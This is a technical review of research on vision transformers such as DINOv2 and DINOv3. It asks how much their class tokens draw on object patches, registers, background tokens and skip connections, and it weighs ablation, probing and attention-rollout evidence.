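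Lappe and Giese also trained a classifier on the full outputs, using one image for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and tested it on restricted outputs. It did poorly on patch-only outputs from the large and giant models. This is somewhat weaker evidence than the CKA scores because the classifier was not trained on restricted outputs. It could fail if removing the registers merely shifted all the vectors in the same direction, whereas such a shift would not change the CKA scores.

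### An extreme photograph

For one photograph, Lappe and Giese compared the patches' contribution to the giant model's attention output with the full output. The attention map looked clean, but the cosine similarity between the two vectors was −0.0092, so they were almost at right angles. The patches' share of the output, by the measure used earlier for single patches, was close to zero.

The patches may still have contributed to the output. The full output is the patch part plus the rest, so it can be at right angles to the patch part only if the rest cancels the patch part along the patch part's own direction. If the patch part was short, this took only a slight opposing component, which could easily arise by chance, but if it was long, removing the patches would have changed the output considerably. Lappe and Giese do not give the lengths. They also say that not every image shows such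 a large disconnect, so the CKA scores are better evidence about the model in general.

### Do registers describe the particular image?

The registers could supply the class token's content only if they differed from image to image, but other researchers had argued that high-norm tokens are almost the same for every image. Lappe and Giese found this to be true of the register with the largest norm in the giant model. Its vectors for different images had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989.

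A few enormous components explain the high cosine similarity. For example, the invented register vectors (1000, 3) and (1000, −3) have a similarity above 0.9999, although their second components have opposite signs. If a normalisation step shrinks both first components to 1, the similarity falls to −0.8. Lappe and Giese found that the normalisation before the attention step does shrink the outsized components, so the layer can use differences that barely affect the original similarity. The CKA results suggest that it does use them in the giant model, since registers with the same content for every image could hardly have reproduced how the class token arranges images.

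### The class token's own earlier state

Removing registers does not necessarily restore the patches' role. The class token can itself store information about the whole image, and the skip connection lets that information bypass the last attention step. To examine this in DINOv2 models without registers, Lappe and Giese compared the lengths of the patch part and the skip part.

In the small, base and large models, both parts were substantial, but in the giant model the skip part was far longer. Lappe and Giese also compared the class token after each layer with its final state. In the three smaller models, the two remained quite different until the last layer, where the similarity jumped. In the giant model, the class token approached its final state gradually and was already very close before the last layer, which made only small corrections.

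Length and cosine similarity can both exaggerate the skip connection's importance, for the same reason they made registers look alike. Marouani and colleagues found that in a large DINOv2 model, some components have large values in the class token and almost none in the patch tokens, or the reverse. If such a component is much the same for every image, it lengthens the skip part without helping to tell images apart. The CKA test avoids this problem by subtracting the average, and it also suggests that the skip connection is important. In the larger models without registers, too, the patch part alone matched the full output poorly.

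| DINOv2 model | Parameters | With registers: match between patch-only and full attention output | Without registers: length of the skip part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 21 million | Almost perfect | Comparable with the patch part |
| Base | 86 million | Almost perfect | Comparable with the patch part |
| Large | 300 million | Clearly worse | Comparable with the patch part |
| Giant | 1.1 billion | Poor, and worse than register-only | Far longer than the patch part |

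The two columns come from different networks, and neither fully accounts for what one class token uses. The register test leaves out the skip connection, and the skip test uses models without registers. If the skip connection also dominates in the giant model with registers, the registers supply most of a small correction to the class token's earlier state. Lappe and Giese leave the relation between the two effects to future work.

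They suggest that very large networks have more capacity than the training task requires and can therefore finish summarising the image before the last layer. They recommend building future models without registers or a class-token skip connection, which would force the last layer to collect the token's content from the patches. They did not train such a model, and the change might well make the class token less accurate.

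### How much the last-layer test can settle

Registers, like the class token, can get information about a particular photograph only from its patches. The giant model's class token may have gathered most of its information from the boat's hull in layer 25, or a register may have gathered that information and passed it on. Cutting the last layer cannot show whether either happened. The poor match in large models is strong evidence against read-out, but it doesn't show whether the final vector depends on the object.

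The good match in smaller models shows that the patches together reproduce the full output, but not that the bright patches matter more than the dim ones, because the test treats all patches as one group. Attention in DINOv2 is fairly even across patches, at least in the large model that Nozawa and colleagues measured, so an average with equal weights might match the full output almost as well as one with the model's own weights. Running the same test with equal weights would show how much the pattern on the map contributes, but Lappe and Giese did not report this.

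*How Register Tokens Reshape Information Flow in Vision Transformers* (Parodi and Segado, 2026), a blog post on small versions of DINOv2 and DINOv3, provides independent evidence that smaller models complete their class token late. Linear classifiers did badly on class tokens from the first nine of twelve layers. For DINOv2 with registers, accuracy was below 6% in those layers, then rose steeply in the last two, to 67.3%. The information may have been present earlier in a form that a linear classifier could not use, but the timing matches the jump that Lappe and Giese saw.

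### Giving an image the wrong registers

The same blog post reported that setting all registers to zero severely damaged the class token, and it called the registers "load-bearing". A later paper by the same group found that much of this damage came from the zeros themselves. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, overwrote the registers after every layer in four different ways:

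- with zeros
- with their average over 5,000 images
- with random noise that had the same mean and variance
- with the registers of other images, shuffled afresh at each layer.

The table gives the accuracy of a linear classifier on the class token for the small models with registers.

| Replacement for the registers | DINOv2 | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 62.0% |
| Zeros | 48.4% | 25.4% |
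| Average | 67.0% | 62.1% |
| Noise | 67.0% | 62.0% |
| Other images' registers | 67.8% | 62.0% |

Only replacing the registers with zeros reduced the class token's accuracy. The class token was as accurate as before when the registers came from other images throughout the network, for example when a photograph of a boat was processed with registers from photographs of dogs. The base models gave the same result.

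Zeros are harmful because a register is never all zeros in normal use. A zeroed register no longer receives its usual share of attention, which the softmax then spreads over other tokens, and the disturbance grows from layer to layer. In the small DINOv3 model, Parodi and colleagues found that the last layer's attention patterns departed from normal 177 times as much with zeros as with averages.

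The result is another reason not to treat attention as a measure of content. In the small models, the class token gave registers 17.9% of its last-layer attention in DINOv2 and 29.1% in DINOv3. In the base models, the shares were 25.6% and 30.6%. Yet the registers' image-specific content made almost no difference to accuracy. According to the blog post, one register in the small DINOv3 model received 21.1% of the class token's attention, but a probe could identify the image's class from that register only 3.0% of the time, compared with 50.1% for another register.

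Baxevanakis and colleagues got a compatible result with a different method. They trained classifiers on the class token and the average of the patch tokens, then added DINOv2's registers to the input. Accuracy fell slightly in the small and base models and rose by 0.12 points in the large one. The other tokens therefore appear to contain any information about an image's class that the registers do.

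This does not contradict the dominance of registers in the giant DINOv2 model, because Parodi and colleagues tested only small and base models, where Lappe and Giese had also found that patches supply nearly everything. Shuffling registers in the giant model would be an informative next step. If registers supply its class token's content, shuffling them should lower accuracy sharply. If accuracy does not drop sharply, the class token's earlier state must be making up for the wrong registers.

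Parodi and colleagues also overwrote the class token after every layer. Replacing it with either zeros or an average reduced classification accuracy to 0.1%, which is chance. This drop was inevitable because the classifier received the same vector for every photograph, though they take it as a sign that the class token's content is specific to the image. To measure what the skip connection contributes, one would have to overwrite the class token just before the last layer, without overwriting that layer's output.

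Zeroing the class token also lowered the score for segmenting VOC photographs from the small DINOv2 model's patch tokens. The score fell from 70.8 to 33.7 without registers, but only from 71.3 to 70.7 with them. Parodi and colleagues infer that patch tokens rely on the class token for global information unless registers are available. Part of the large drop may again be due to the zeros themselves, as it was when the registers were zeroed.

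### The original DINO and DINOv3

The original DINO models are small or base size and have no registers. Darcet and colleagues found no high-norm tokens in the base model, and Baxevanakis and colleagues found none in the small one. The class token's own earlier state is therefore the main alternative to the patches as a source of information. In DINOv2 models of the same sizes, this state contributes a good deal. But the last layer still changes the class token substantially, and the part of the attention output that comes from the patches matches the full output.

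The last attention step in DINO therefore probably takes most of its content from patches, but this is an inference from a related model, DINOv2. DINOv2 trained on far more images and had an additional task for the patch tokens, predicting the content of masked patches. Either difference could change what the last layer does. DINO's models are public and small, so repeating Lappe and Giese's test on them would take little compute.

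No comparable test of DINOv3's last layer seems to exist. Results with shuffled registers suggest that its small and base versions do not need image-specific registers for classification. Its largest model has 6.7 billion parameters, about six times as many as the giant DINOv2. If the trend with size continues, that model's last-layer attention map should be a poor guide to where the class token's content comes from.

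*DINOv3* (2025) reports another effect that would complicate such a test. With four registers, the patch tokens' lengths remained stable throughout training, but the tokens became increasingly similar to the class token. Segmentation from patch tokens got worse after about 200,000 training steps, while classification from the class token continued to improve. A new loss that keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of the model largely repaired the segmentation. If many patch tokens contain some of the same summary as the class token, a patch-only output could match the full output almost regardless of which patches the map highlights.

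## What patch tokens and the class token contain

Earlier layers mix the patch tokens, so the token at a bright cell on the attention map may hold content from anywhere in the picture. In at least some models, background tokens carry information about the object. The class token also holds information about more than the highlighted object, including the background in DINO and the positions of several people and animals at once in DINOv3. It is less clear how much of each vector this extra content makes up.

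### Mixing in a three-patch image

This example uses invented numbers for an image with three patches (boat, water and sky) and a network with two layers. In the first layer the patch tokens exchange content, and in the second the class token collects it. The example simplifies the arithmetic by treating each token as a mixture whose shares add up to one and assuming that the class token collects nothing in the first layer.

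| Position | Boat content after layer 1 | Water content | Sky content | Class token's attention in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 40% | 50% | 10% | 80% |
| Water | 10% | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Sky | 10% | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Class token receives | 34% | 49% | 17% | |

Water makes up 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.49 of what the class token receives. Although the map puts 80% of the attention on the boat, almost half of the content comes from the water, mostly through the boat's position.

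The class token can also receive object content through background tokens. Suppose that after the first layer the water token is 70% boat, 20% water and 10% sky, the boat token is 80% boat, and the sky token is still 10% boat. If the class token gives 80% of its attention to the water token and 10% to each of the others, the boat's share of what it receives is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.65. The attention map highlights the water, but the class token receives mostly boat content. DINOv2's high-norm tokens are an extreme case, since a probe could name an aircraft from a token that began as empty sky.

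### Attention rollout

The same calculation works for any number of layers. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, called it attention rollout. They average the heads of layer *l* into one table of attention weights *Ā*, mix it with the identity matrix *I* to represent the skip connection, and multiply the results across layers:

$$M^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bar{A}^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R^{(l)} = M^{(l)}R^{(l-1)}, \qquad R^{(0)} = I$$

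After the last layer, the class token's row of *R* estimates what share of its content came from each original patch.

The estimate treats all heads as equally important. It also assumes that content passes between tokens in proportion to attention, so it leaves out the value vectors, the matrix that combines the heads and the feed-forward steps. It gives the skip connection half of the weight in every layer. Under that rule, a token always keeps at least half of its own content in a single layer, so the boat token in the table would be impossible.

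The share of a token's own content guaranteed to remain after many layers depends largely on the assumed weight. After eleven layers, it is 0.5¹¹, or 0.05%, with a weight of 0.5, and 31% with a weight of 0.9. Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, points out that DINOv2 rescales the output of each step by learned factors, so a weight of 0.5 isn't exactly right for that model.

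Rola's paper studies how quickly rollout makes all tokens alike. It uses the Dobrushin coefficient *κ*, which is half the summed absolute difference between the two most dissimilar rows of a table. A value of 0 means that every token has the same mixture. For one layer of rollout,

$$\kappa(M) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \kappa(\bar{A})\big)$$

and the coefficient of the whole product is at most the product of the layers' coefficients. If *κ(Ā)* were 0.5 in each of 24 layers, the final coefficient could not exceed 0.75²⁴, or about 0.001, and rollout would assign nearly the same mixture to every token. Real patch tokens in large DINOv2 models differ enough for a linear classifier to segment photographs with them, so a rollout this even would overstate the mixing.

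Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout only on language models. In a small six-layer model that predicted whether a missing verb was singular or plural, they blanked out one word at a time and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. The rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for last-layer attention and 0.71 for rollout. For a larger model that classified the sentiment of sentences, they compared both methods with gradients instead, and the correlations were only 0.09 and 0.13. Rollout is a reasonable correction to a last-layer map, but these results give little reason to trust its values for DINO.

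### How local patch tokens remain

In a ViT-B/16 trained with labels, each patch token mostly represents its own part of the image until late in the network. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues plotted where individual features were active in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022). A feature in layer 5 that responded to gravel was active on the gravel around a lizard but not on the lizard. In the last layer, activity was fairly uniform across the image.

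Ghiasi and colleagues then applied the class token's classifier, without retraining, to the final patch tokens one position at a time. Its accuracy averaged 75.75% across positions and reached 80.16% at the best one, compared with 84.20% on the class token. The classifier could thus usually identify the object from a single final patch token, taken from almost any part of the grid.

But the class token attends to the patch tokens as they enter the last layer, before that layer mixes them again to produce these final tokens. The local features in earlier layers suggest that object and background tokens still differed considerably at that point. Ghiasi and colleagues also kept the class token out of the first eleven layers and inserted it in the twelfth with the same value for every image. Accuracy was still 78.61%, so in this model one layer could collect most of the information needed for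 classification.

*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) found a similar order of events by measuring how much each layer changes each token. Patch tokens changed mainly in the early layers, while the class token hardly changed at first and then changed rapidly in the later layers.

For self-supervised models, the broadest comparison comes from Yu, Franzen and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding*. They collected patch tokens, keys, queries and values from every layer of ten kinds of model, and sorted each set into 27 clusters across many COCO photographs. If the clusters match labelled regions such as sky, grass and animals, the vectors mostly describe what is at each position. If instead the bottom-left corner of every photograph falls into the same cluster, the vectors mostly encode the position itself.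 They measured this positional effect as

$$\frac{I(P;C)}{H(C)}$$

where *I* is the mutual information between a pixel's position *P* and its cluster *C*, and *H* is the entropy of the clusters.

In DINO, the keys showed a positional effect in layers 2 and 3 that faded in deeper layers. In MAE, the effect appeared from about the middle of the network onward, and in DINOv3 it was strong in the keys of every layer. In all three models, the patch tokens were less positional than the keys, except in DINOv3's last layers. In the large DINOv3 model, the clustering often labelled the top of the picture "ceiling" and the bottom "floor" regardless of what was there. Across models and layers, segmentation tended to be worse where the positional effect was stronger (correlation −0.59). The clusters usually matched the labelled regions best in the middle of the network rather than at the end.

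Yu and colleagues also measured how much a patch's position determines where it attends. In DINO this dependence fell sharply in the deeper layers, so patches all over the image attended to mostly the same places, as Park and colleagues had found. In DINOv2 with registers, patches still attended mainly to their neighbours. DINO's deeper layers therefore probably spread content from a few shared places to every token, while those of DINOv2 with registers mix content more locally. This is an inference from attention weights, which are an imperfect measure of content.

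Clustering also shows only the dominant pattern in the tokens. A token over the boat may fall into a "boat" cluster and still carry information about the water in directions that barely affect the clustering. Changing only the water's pixels and measuring how much the boat's tokens change would be a more direct test, but none of these studies reports one.

### Object information in background tokens

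Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, argue that vision transformers routinely move information about the object into background tokens. Their main measure is the patch score, the cosine similarity between a final patch token *x* and the class token *c*:

$$S_i = \frac{x_i \cdot c}{\lVert x_i \rVert\,\lVert c \rVert}$$

They then checked how often the highest-scoring patch lay inside the box around the object, using ImageNet photographs with a single labelled object. For comparison, they ran the same test on ResNets, which are convolutional networks without a class token, and used the average of all positions instead.

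| Training | ResNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| With labels | 68.4% | 42.7% |
| DINO | 71.1% | 45.3% |
| OpenCLIP | 53.9% | 39.8% |

In more than half the photographs, the token most similar to the transformer's class token was outside the object's box. Adding registers did not help. With registers, the score was 41.5% for the model trained with labels and 37.6% for OpenCLIP.

Shi and colleagues also masked patches in the photograph and reran a ViT-B/16 trained with labels. Masking the highest-scoring patches did not reduce accuracy, even when they covered more than half of the image, and raised it by up to 1.2 points. Masking the lowest-scoring patches reduced accuracy by up to 60 points when 70% of the patches were masked. So although the tokens at high-scoring positions resembled the summary of the image, the classifier did not need the pixels there. Shi and colleagues conclude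 that those tokens had absorbed information from the object.

That conclusion is plausible for networks trained with labels. The single-token test by Ghiasi and colleagues supports it, since a classifier could identify the object from tokens all over the grid. Shi and colleagues also trained a small transformer whose patches could attend only within small windows, which limited how far information could travel. The share of top-scoring patches inside the box rose from 50.1% to 59.8%, but accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%. Long-range mixing therefore seems to help classification but make the content harder to locate.

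There is less evidence for DINO. Shi and colleagues mention consistent trends under self-supervised training, but their masking results are for the model trained with labels. DINO's class token also summarises the whole image, so a background patch of water may score high because the class token contains information about the water. The patch score can't distinguish this from the water token containing information about the object.

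The highest-scoring patch also does not represent the rest. Shi and colleagues turned all of DINO's patch scores into masks on VOC12 and got an IoU of 47.7, similar to what others obtained from DINO's attention maps. They also retrained DINO so that the class token's content came from patches with stable features. The top patch then fell inside the box 69.7% of the time, but they report no classification accuracy for this version, so it is unclear whether the class token lost anything useful.

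There is better evidence of object information in background tokens for DINOv2. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the base model with registers. This is a small network that rewrites each token as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$a \approx zD$$

Here *a* is the token, *D* contains 32,000 directions called concepts, and *z* contains their strengths, about eight of which are above zero for each token. The sums reproduced over 88% of the variation in the tokens. To find out which concepts matter for a task, Fel and colleagues multiplied each concept's average strength by its effect on a linear classifier's output.

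Some of the concepts used for classification, which Fel and colleagues call "Elsewhere" concepts, were active everywhere in the image except on the object. For such a concept to help recognise a rabbit, its strength at a patch of grass presumably has to depend on whether a rabbit is elsewhere in the image. The grass token would then contain information from outside its own patch. However, the classifier was added after DINOv2 was trained, so although the result shows that a classifier can use these positions, it doesn't show what DINOv2's own class token takes from them.

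### Removing the exchange between patches

Subramaniam, Conwell and colleagues (2025), in *Network of Theseus (Like the ship)*, replaced every attention step in DINOv2, which lets patches exchange information, with a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately. They trained the replacements layer by layer, in order, so that their outputs arranged images in the same way as the original layers' outputs. They then trained the converted network on ImageNet labels for 100 rounds.

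The original model classified 81.03% of ImageNet images correctly. The converted model reached 72.56% using CKA to measure the match between layers, and 73.02% using a measure based on nearest neighbours. A network with the same replacements but no matching stage reached 68.72%. Subramaniam and colleagues conclude that communication between tokens is unnecessary for image classification.

According to an appendix, the last layer still aggregates over the tokens to predict a label, so the conversion removed the exchange between patches before that layer but kept a final pooling step. It also lowered accuracy by eight points. The result supports the narrower claim that separate descriptions of small patches, pooled at the end, contain much of the information needed to name an ImageNet object.

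The converted network does not show that the original DINOv2 mixes little information between tokens, because it has new weights and learned from labels. Matching its layers to those of an untrained DINOv2 instead, again with CKA, still led to 70.39% accuracy, so training on labels accounts for most of the final accuracy. Subramaniam and colleagues also examined the original model's attention maps for a set of photographs and found that patches attended mostly to themselves and their neighbours. This agrees with Yu and colleagues' measurements of DINOv2 with registers, but information can still travel a long way through short steps over many layers.

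### What probes find in the class token

Classification accuracy shows that the class token identifies objects. Researchers train probes to find out what else it contains. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) probed for object positions in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*. They generated 20,000 simple drawn scenes, half in an underwater style and half in a western style. Each scene contained four people and two animals, all in varying positions.

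A linear probe on the class token of the base DINOv3 model predicted the twelve coordinates with an average *R*² of 0.88 on new scenes. An *R*² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average position. The same kind of probe on the average of the patch tokens reached 0.82. The class-token probe predicted the people's positions better, at 0.89 against 0.77, and the smaller animals' positions slightly worse, at 0.87 against 0.91.

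The class token contained information about the positions of six figures at once, although the model was not trained to predict positions. A summary of one highlighted object would not contain all of this information. However, the scenes are far simpler than photographs, and the probe had to handle only one fixed cast of characters in each style.

The Waterbirds experiment by Balasubramanian and colleagues found information about land and water backgrounds in DINO's class token. This is a coarse distinction between scenes, and the experiment did not test finer categories such as kitchens and beaches. Neither this experiment nor the one with drawn scenes tested for information about the number of objects, and the drawn scenes could not have been used for that because each contained six figures.

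### Decodable and used

A successful probe shows that information is present in a form the probe can read, but not that the information makes up much of the vector or that anything depends on it.

Kutluozen and colleagues show that a linear probe can decode variables from a network that never learned to represent them. They passed two hidden variables through a network with random weights, and once it was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both almost perfectly. This works because enough random features can be combined linearly to approximate nearly any smooth function of the input. The same problem affects real models. On the drawn scenes, probes on an untrained copy of DINOv3 reached an *R*² of 0.33, or 0.66 with better tuning. On 3D Shapes, a set of simple rendered scenes, probes on trained and untrained networks did equally well.

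They therefore also ran the prediction backwards, from the known properties *z* to the vector *f*:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f - Wz - \mu \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f - \mathbb{E}f \rVert^2}$$

The fitted matrix *W* and constant *μ* give the best linear prediction of the vector from *z*, and the score is the share of the vector's variation that this prediction explains. Suppose a class token had only two numbers, one equal to the boat's position with variance 1 and the other unrelated to it with variance 99. A probe would recover the position perfectly, but the position would explain only 1% of the variation.

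For DINOv3's class token, the twelve coordinates explained 18% of the variation, compared with 2% in the untrained copy. Training therefore added information about position, which this comparison shows more clearly than the probes did. But most of the variation was not a linear function of the positions, even in scenes that differed in little else. Positions probably explain a smaller share in photographs, where far more varies. From the small to the large DINOv3 model, the probe's *R*² rose from 0.855 to 0.914 while the reverse score fell from 0.257 to 0.169, so positions became easier to decode while explaining less of the vector's variation.

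Control tasks address a different worry, that a probe's accuracy comes from its own learning rather than from information in the tokens. A researcher assigns arbitrary labels, for example by tossing a coin for each breed of dog, and trains the same probe to predict them. If it does nearly as well on these labels as on meaningful ones, its accuracy mostly reflects its capacity to memorise. Other controls change the images. *What DINO saw* (2026) trained probes to predict a patch's position from the tokens of the small DINOv2 model, then repeated the test on textures and white noise, where the content gives no clue to the position.

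Such controls make it more likely that the information is in the representation, but showing that something uses it requires an intervention. In small DINO-family models, Parodi and colleagues found that the register from which a probe could best decode an image's class was also the one whose removal disturbed attention most. These results don't establish that the network uses the register's content, and swapping in registers from other images left the class token's accuracy unchanged.

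The network does nothing more with the class token's final vector, so only something that reads the vector, such as a classifier or an image search, can "use" the information in it. A classifier can ignore the animals' positions entirely, but the vector still depends on them, since a probe could not otherwise predict them from it in new scenes. Probes can therefore settle whether the class token holds more than the highlighted object, and in DINOv3 it does. For DINO, the Waterbirds experiment went beyond probing by intervening, and showed that a classifier used background information. Neither result gives the relative size of the effects. The water in the boat photograph may be easy to decode from the class token even if painting over the water would change the vector much less than painting over the boat.

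## What happens to the class token when patches are removed

Researchers test how much a model relies on part of an image by removing that part and measuring how much the output changes. In a classifier built on DINO, a patch outside the object's box has on average about a third as much influence as a patch inside it. DINO's attention also tends to be most concentrated on the object in the photographs where the predictions depend on it most. This pattern is much weaker in other networks. But when the object is small, the background contains many more patches, which together may matter as much as the object. The experiments also measure only predictions, so they don't show how much the class token's vector itself changes.

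### Deleting a patch instead of painting over it

A convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels. To hide part of a photograph from it, a researcher has to fill that part with something else, such as black, noise or a blur. The network processes the fill too, and the fill can itself suggest a class. In *Detecting Regional Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers via Token Discarding*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) gave several partly masked photographs to ResNet-50, a convolutional network. It classified a brambling, a small bird, as a crossword puzzle and a corgi as a doormat.

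This distortion is called missingness bias. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues argued that transformers can avoid it. A vision transformer accepts a sequence of any length, so a researcher can delete a patch token before the first layer and run the network on the rest. The remaining tokens keep their original position embeddings. In the examples Kang and colleagues show, vision transformers still named the object correctly from the remaining tokens.

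Deleting a patch token at the start of the network also removes everything it would have passed to other tokens, so it tests the effect of that image region. Lappe and Giese instead cut patches out of the last layer, where the class token and the registers keep whatever information they had already received from those patches.

Removing tokens has side effects, however. Deleting every token on the boat leaves a boat-shaped gap in the positions, which the network could in principle use to recognise the boat. MAE was also trained on images with random patches missing, while DINO was trained on complete rectangular crops, so removing a token may affect MAE less even if it relies on that token just as much. Deleting the same number of patches at random is a useful control, because any damage from the gaps themselves should appear there too.

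### A change in the vector and a change in a prediction

Reliance, as defined at the start, concerns the class token's final vector. If *c* is that vector for the whole image and *c₋ₛ* is the vector after removing a set of patches *S*, one simple measure of the change is the cosine distance:

$$D(S) = 1 - \frac{c \cdot c_{-S}}{\lVert c \rVert\,\lVert c_{-S} \rVert}$$

The class token relies on the highlighted patches if *D* is larger for them than for other sets with the same number of patches. Computing *D* requires no labels or classifier, which suits a network trained without labels. But the experiments below all measure a classifier's confidence or accuracy instead, which can lead to a different conclusion.

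Suppose the class token has only two numbers, and a boat classifier uses only the first. The token is (3, 4) for the full photograph. Removing the water changes it to (3, 0), and removing the hull changes it to (2, 4).

| Patches removed | Class token | Cosine distance | Number the classifier uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4) | 0 | 3 |
| Water | (3, 0) | 0.40 | 3 |
| Hull | (2, 4) | 0.02 | 2 |

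The vector depends mostly on the water, while the prediction depends only on the hull.

Another drawback of confidence is that it hardly changes when it is already high. With two classes whose scores differ by 6, the softmax gives the leading class 99.8%. If a removal reduces the difference to 4, confidence falls by less than two points, to 98.2%. A second removal that reduces the difference by another 2 lowers confidence by ten points, to 88.1%. Accuracy is an even cruder measure, because it changes only when a different class scores highest.

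### One token at a time

Kang and colleagues wanted to find photographs that a network classifies from the wrong evidence, such as a watermark. (A later version of their paper has the title *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*.) They compared three ViT-B/16 networks, one trained with labels, one with DINO and one with MAE. For each photograph they deleted one of the 196 patch tokens, recorded the classifier's confidence in the correct class, put the token back and moved on to the next. The influence of patch *k* is

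$$z_k = \left|\,\hat{y} - \hat{y}^{(-k)}\right|$$

where *ŷ* is the confidence with all patches and *ŷ*⁽⁻ᵏ⁾ the confidence without patch *k*. They then compared the patches outside the object's bounding box with those inside it, in two ways:

$$R_{\text{avg}} = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{k \in \text{out}}\, z_k}{\operatorname{mean}_{k \in \text{in}}\, z_k}, \qquad R_{\max} = \frac{\max_{k \in \text{out}}\, z_k}{\max_{k \in \text{in}}\, z_k}$$

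A ratio below 1 means patches inside the box matter more than those outside. The average ratio compares typical patches inside and outside the box, and the maximum ratio compares the most influential patch from each group.

They used the ImageNet validation set, but left out 11,221 photographs whose box covers more than 160 patches, because they have hardly any background to compare with. The table gives the mean ratios for the 26,317 remaining photographs that all three networks classified correctly.

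| Patches in the box | Average ratio: DINO | Labels | MAE | Maximum ratio: DINO | Labels | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sizes | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1–40 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 41–80 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| 81–120 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 121–160 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.57 |

At every size, DINO's predictions depend more on the object, per patch, than the other two networks' predictions do. This is the best evidence so far that DINO relies on objects, and it comes from changing the input rather than inspecting an attention map.

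The ratios varied a good deal around these averages. DINO's maximum ratio averaged 4.83 for photographs of ping-pong balls, so the most influential patch outside the box had, on average, nearly five times the influence of the most influential patch inside it. The figure was 3.69 for space bars and 3.26 for ice-hockey pucks. A ping-pong ball may fill a single patch, and Kang and colleagues found that in sports photographs the networks often depended on the player instead. Among the 12,458 photographs that at least one network got wrong, DINO's maximum ratio averaged 1.47 when the box covered 40 patches or fewer.

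The individual effects are also small. Deleting the most influential token changed the DINO classifier's confidence by 0.05 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and deleting the 20 most influential together changed it by 0.21. For MAE, the figures were 0.03 and 0.08. The formula ignores the sign of these changes, so a high ratio shows that the background affects the prediction, but the effect may be harmful.

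Kang and colleagues do not describe how they trained the ImageNet classifiers, so it is unclear whether the DINO results apply to DINO's own class token. The results do if the researchers froze DINO and trained only a classifier, but if they trained the whole network further, the labels partly changed the network they tested.

Kang and colleagues probably trained the whole MAE network with labels, and they may have done the same with DINO. All three networks correctly classified the same 68% of the photographs left after filtering, so MAE alone must have been right on at least 68%. A linear classifier on the class token of a frozen MAE reaches only 67.8% on the full validation set. It could match the 68% only if the other two networks were also right on practically every photograph that MAE got right, which is unlikely.

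### Influence per patch and in total

An average ratio of 0.26 sounds as if the background hardly matters, but it compares one patch with one patch. To compare the whole background with the whole object, the ratio has to be multiplied by the number of patches on each side:

$$\frac{\text{total outside}}{\text{total inside}} = R_{\text{avg}} \times \frac{n_{\text{out}}}{n_{\text{in}}}$$

If the box covers 40 patches, 156 lie outside it, and 0.26 × 156 / 40 is about 1.0, so the background as a whole has about as much influence as the object. The table repeats the calculation for other sizes, using DINO's average ratio for each box's size group.

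| Patches in the box | Patches outside | DINO's average ratio | Total outside divided by total inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 176 | 0.26 | 2.3 |
| 40 | 156 | 0.26 | 1.0 |
| 80 | 116 | 0.30 | 0.4 |
| 120 | 76 | 0.34 | 0.2 |
| 160 | 36 | 0.37 | 0.1 |

These totals are only illustrative, because the effects of deleting patches one at a time may not add up to the effect of deleting them together. Still, they show that the same measurements can support the conclusion that DINO relies on the object when the object is large, and that it relies on the scene at least as much when the object is small.

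The boxes make the comparison slightly less precise. A box around a boat with a tall mast counts a lot of sky as part of the object. When Kang and colleagues used outlines instead, the average ratio tended to fall because the inside no longer contained background patches with little influence. The maximum ratio tended to rise a little because a tight outline can exclude an influential patch at the object's edge.

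### Patches that can stand in for each other

Deleting patches one at a time fails when two patches provide the same evidence. Suppose a classifier recognises the boat from either the hull or the sail, and the water adds a little confidence:

| Patches removed | Confidence in "boat" | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | |
| Hull | 0.90 | 0 |
| Sail | 0.90 | 0 |
| Water | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Hull and sail | 0.10 | 0.80 |

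The prediction depends almost entirely on the hull and the sail, but this shows only when both are removed together. When patches are removed one at a time, removing the hull or the sail has no effect on the prediction, and only the water appears to matter.

Adding up separate influences can also overstate their combined effect. If the classifier needed both the hull and the sail, removing either one would lower its confidence by 0.80, and so would removing both. The two influences would add up to 1.60, twice the effect of removing both.

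Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* that when several patches encode similar evidence, removing one may change little, so a deletion test can understate its importance. This probably affects some parts of a photograph more than others. Open water consists of many nearly identical patches, any of which can replace another, while a boat may have only one mast. The ratios that Kang and colleagues measured may therefore understate the role of a uniform background. They may also understate the role of the inside of a large, uniform object, such as the side of a whale, so the direction of the error is uncertain.

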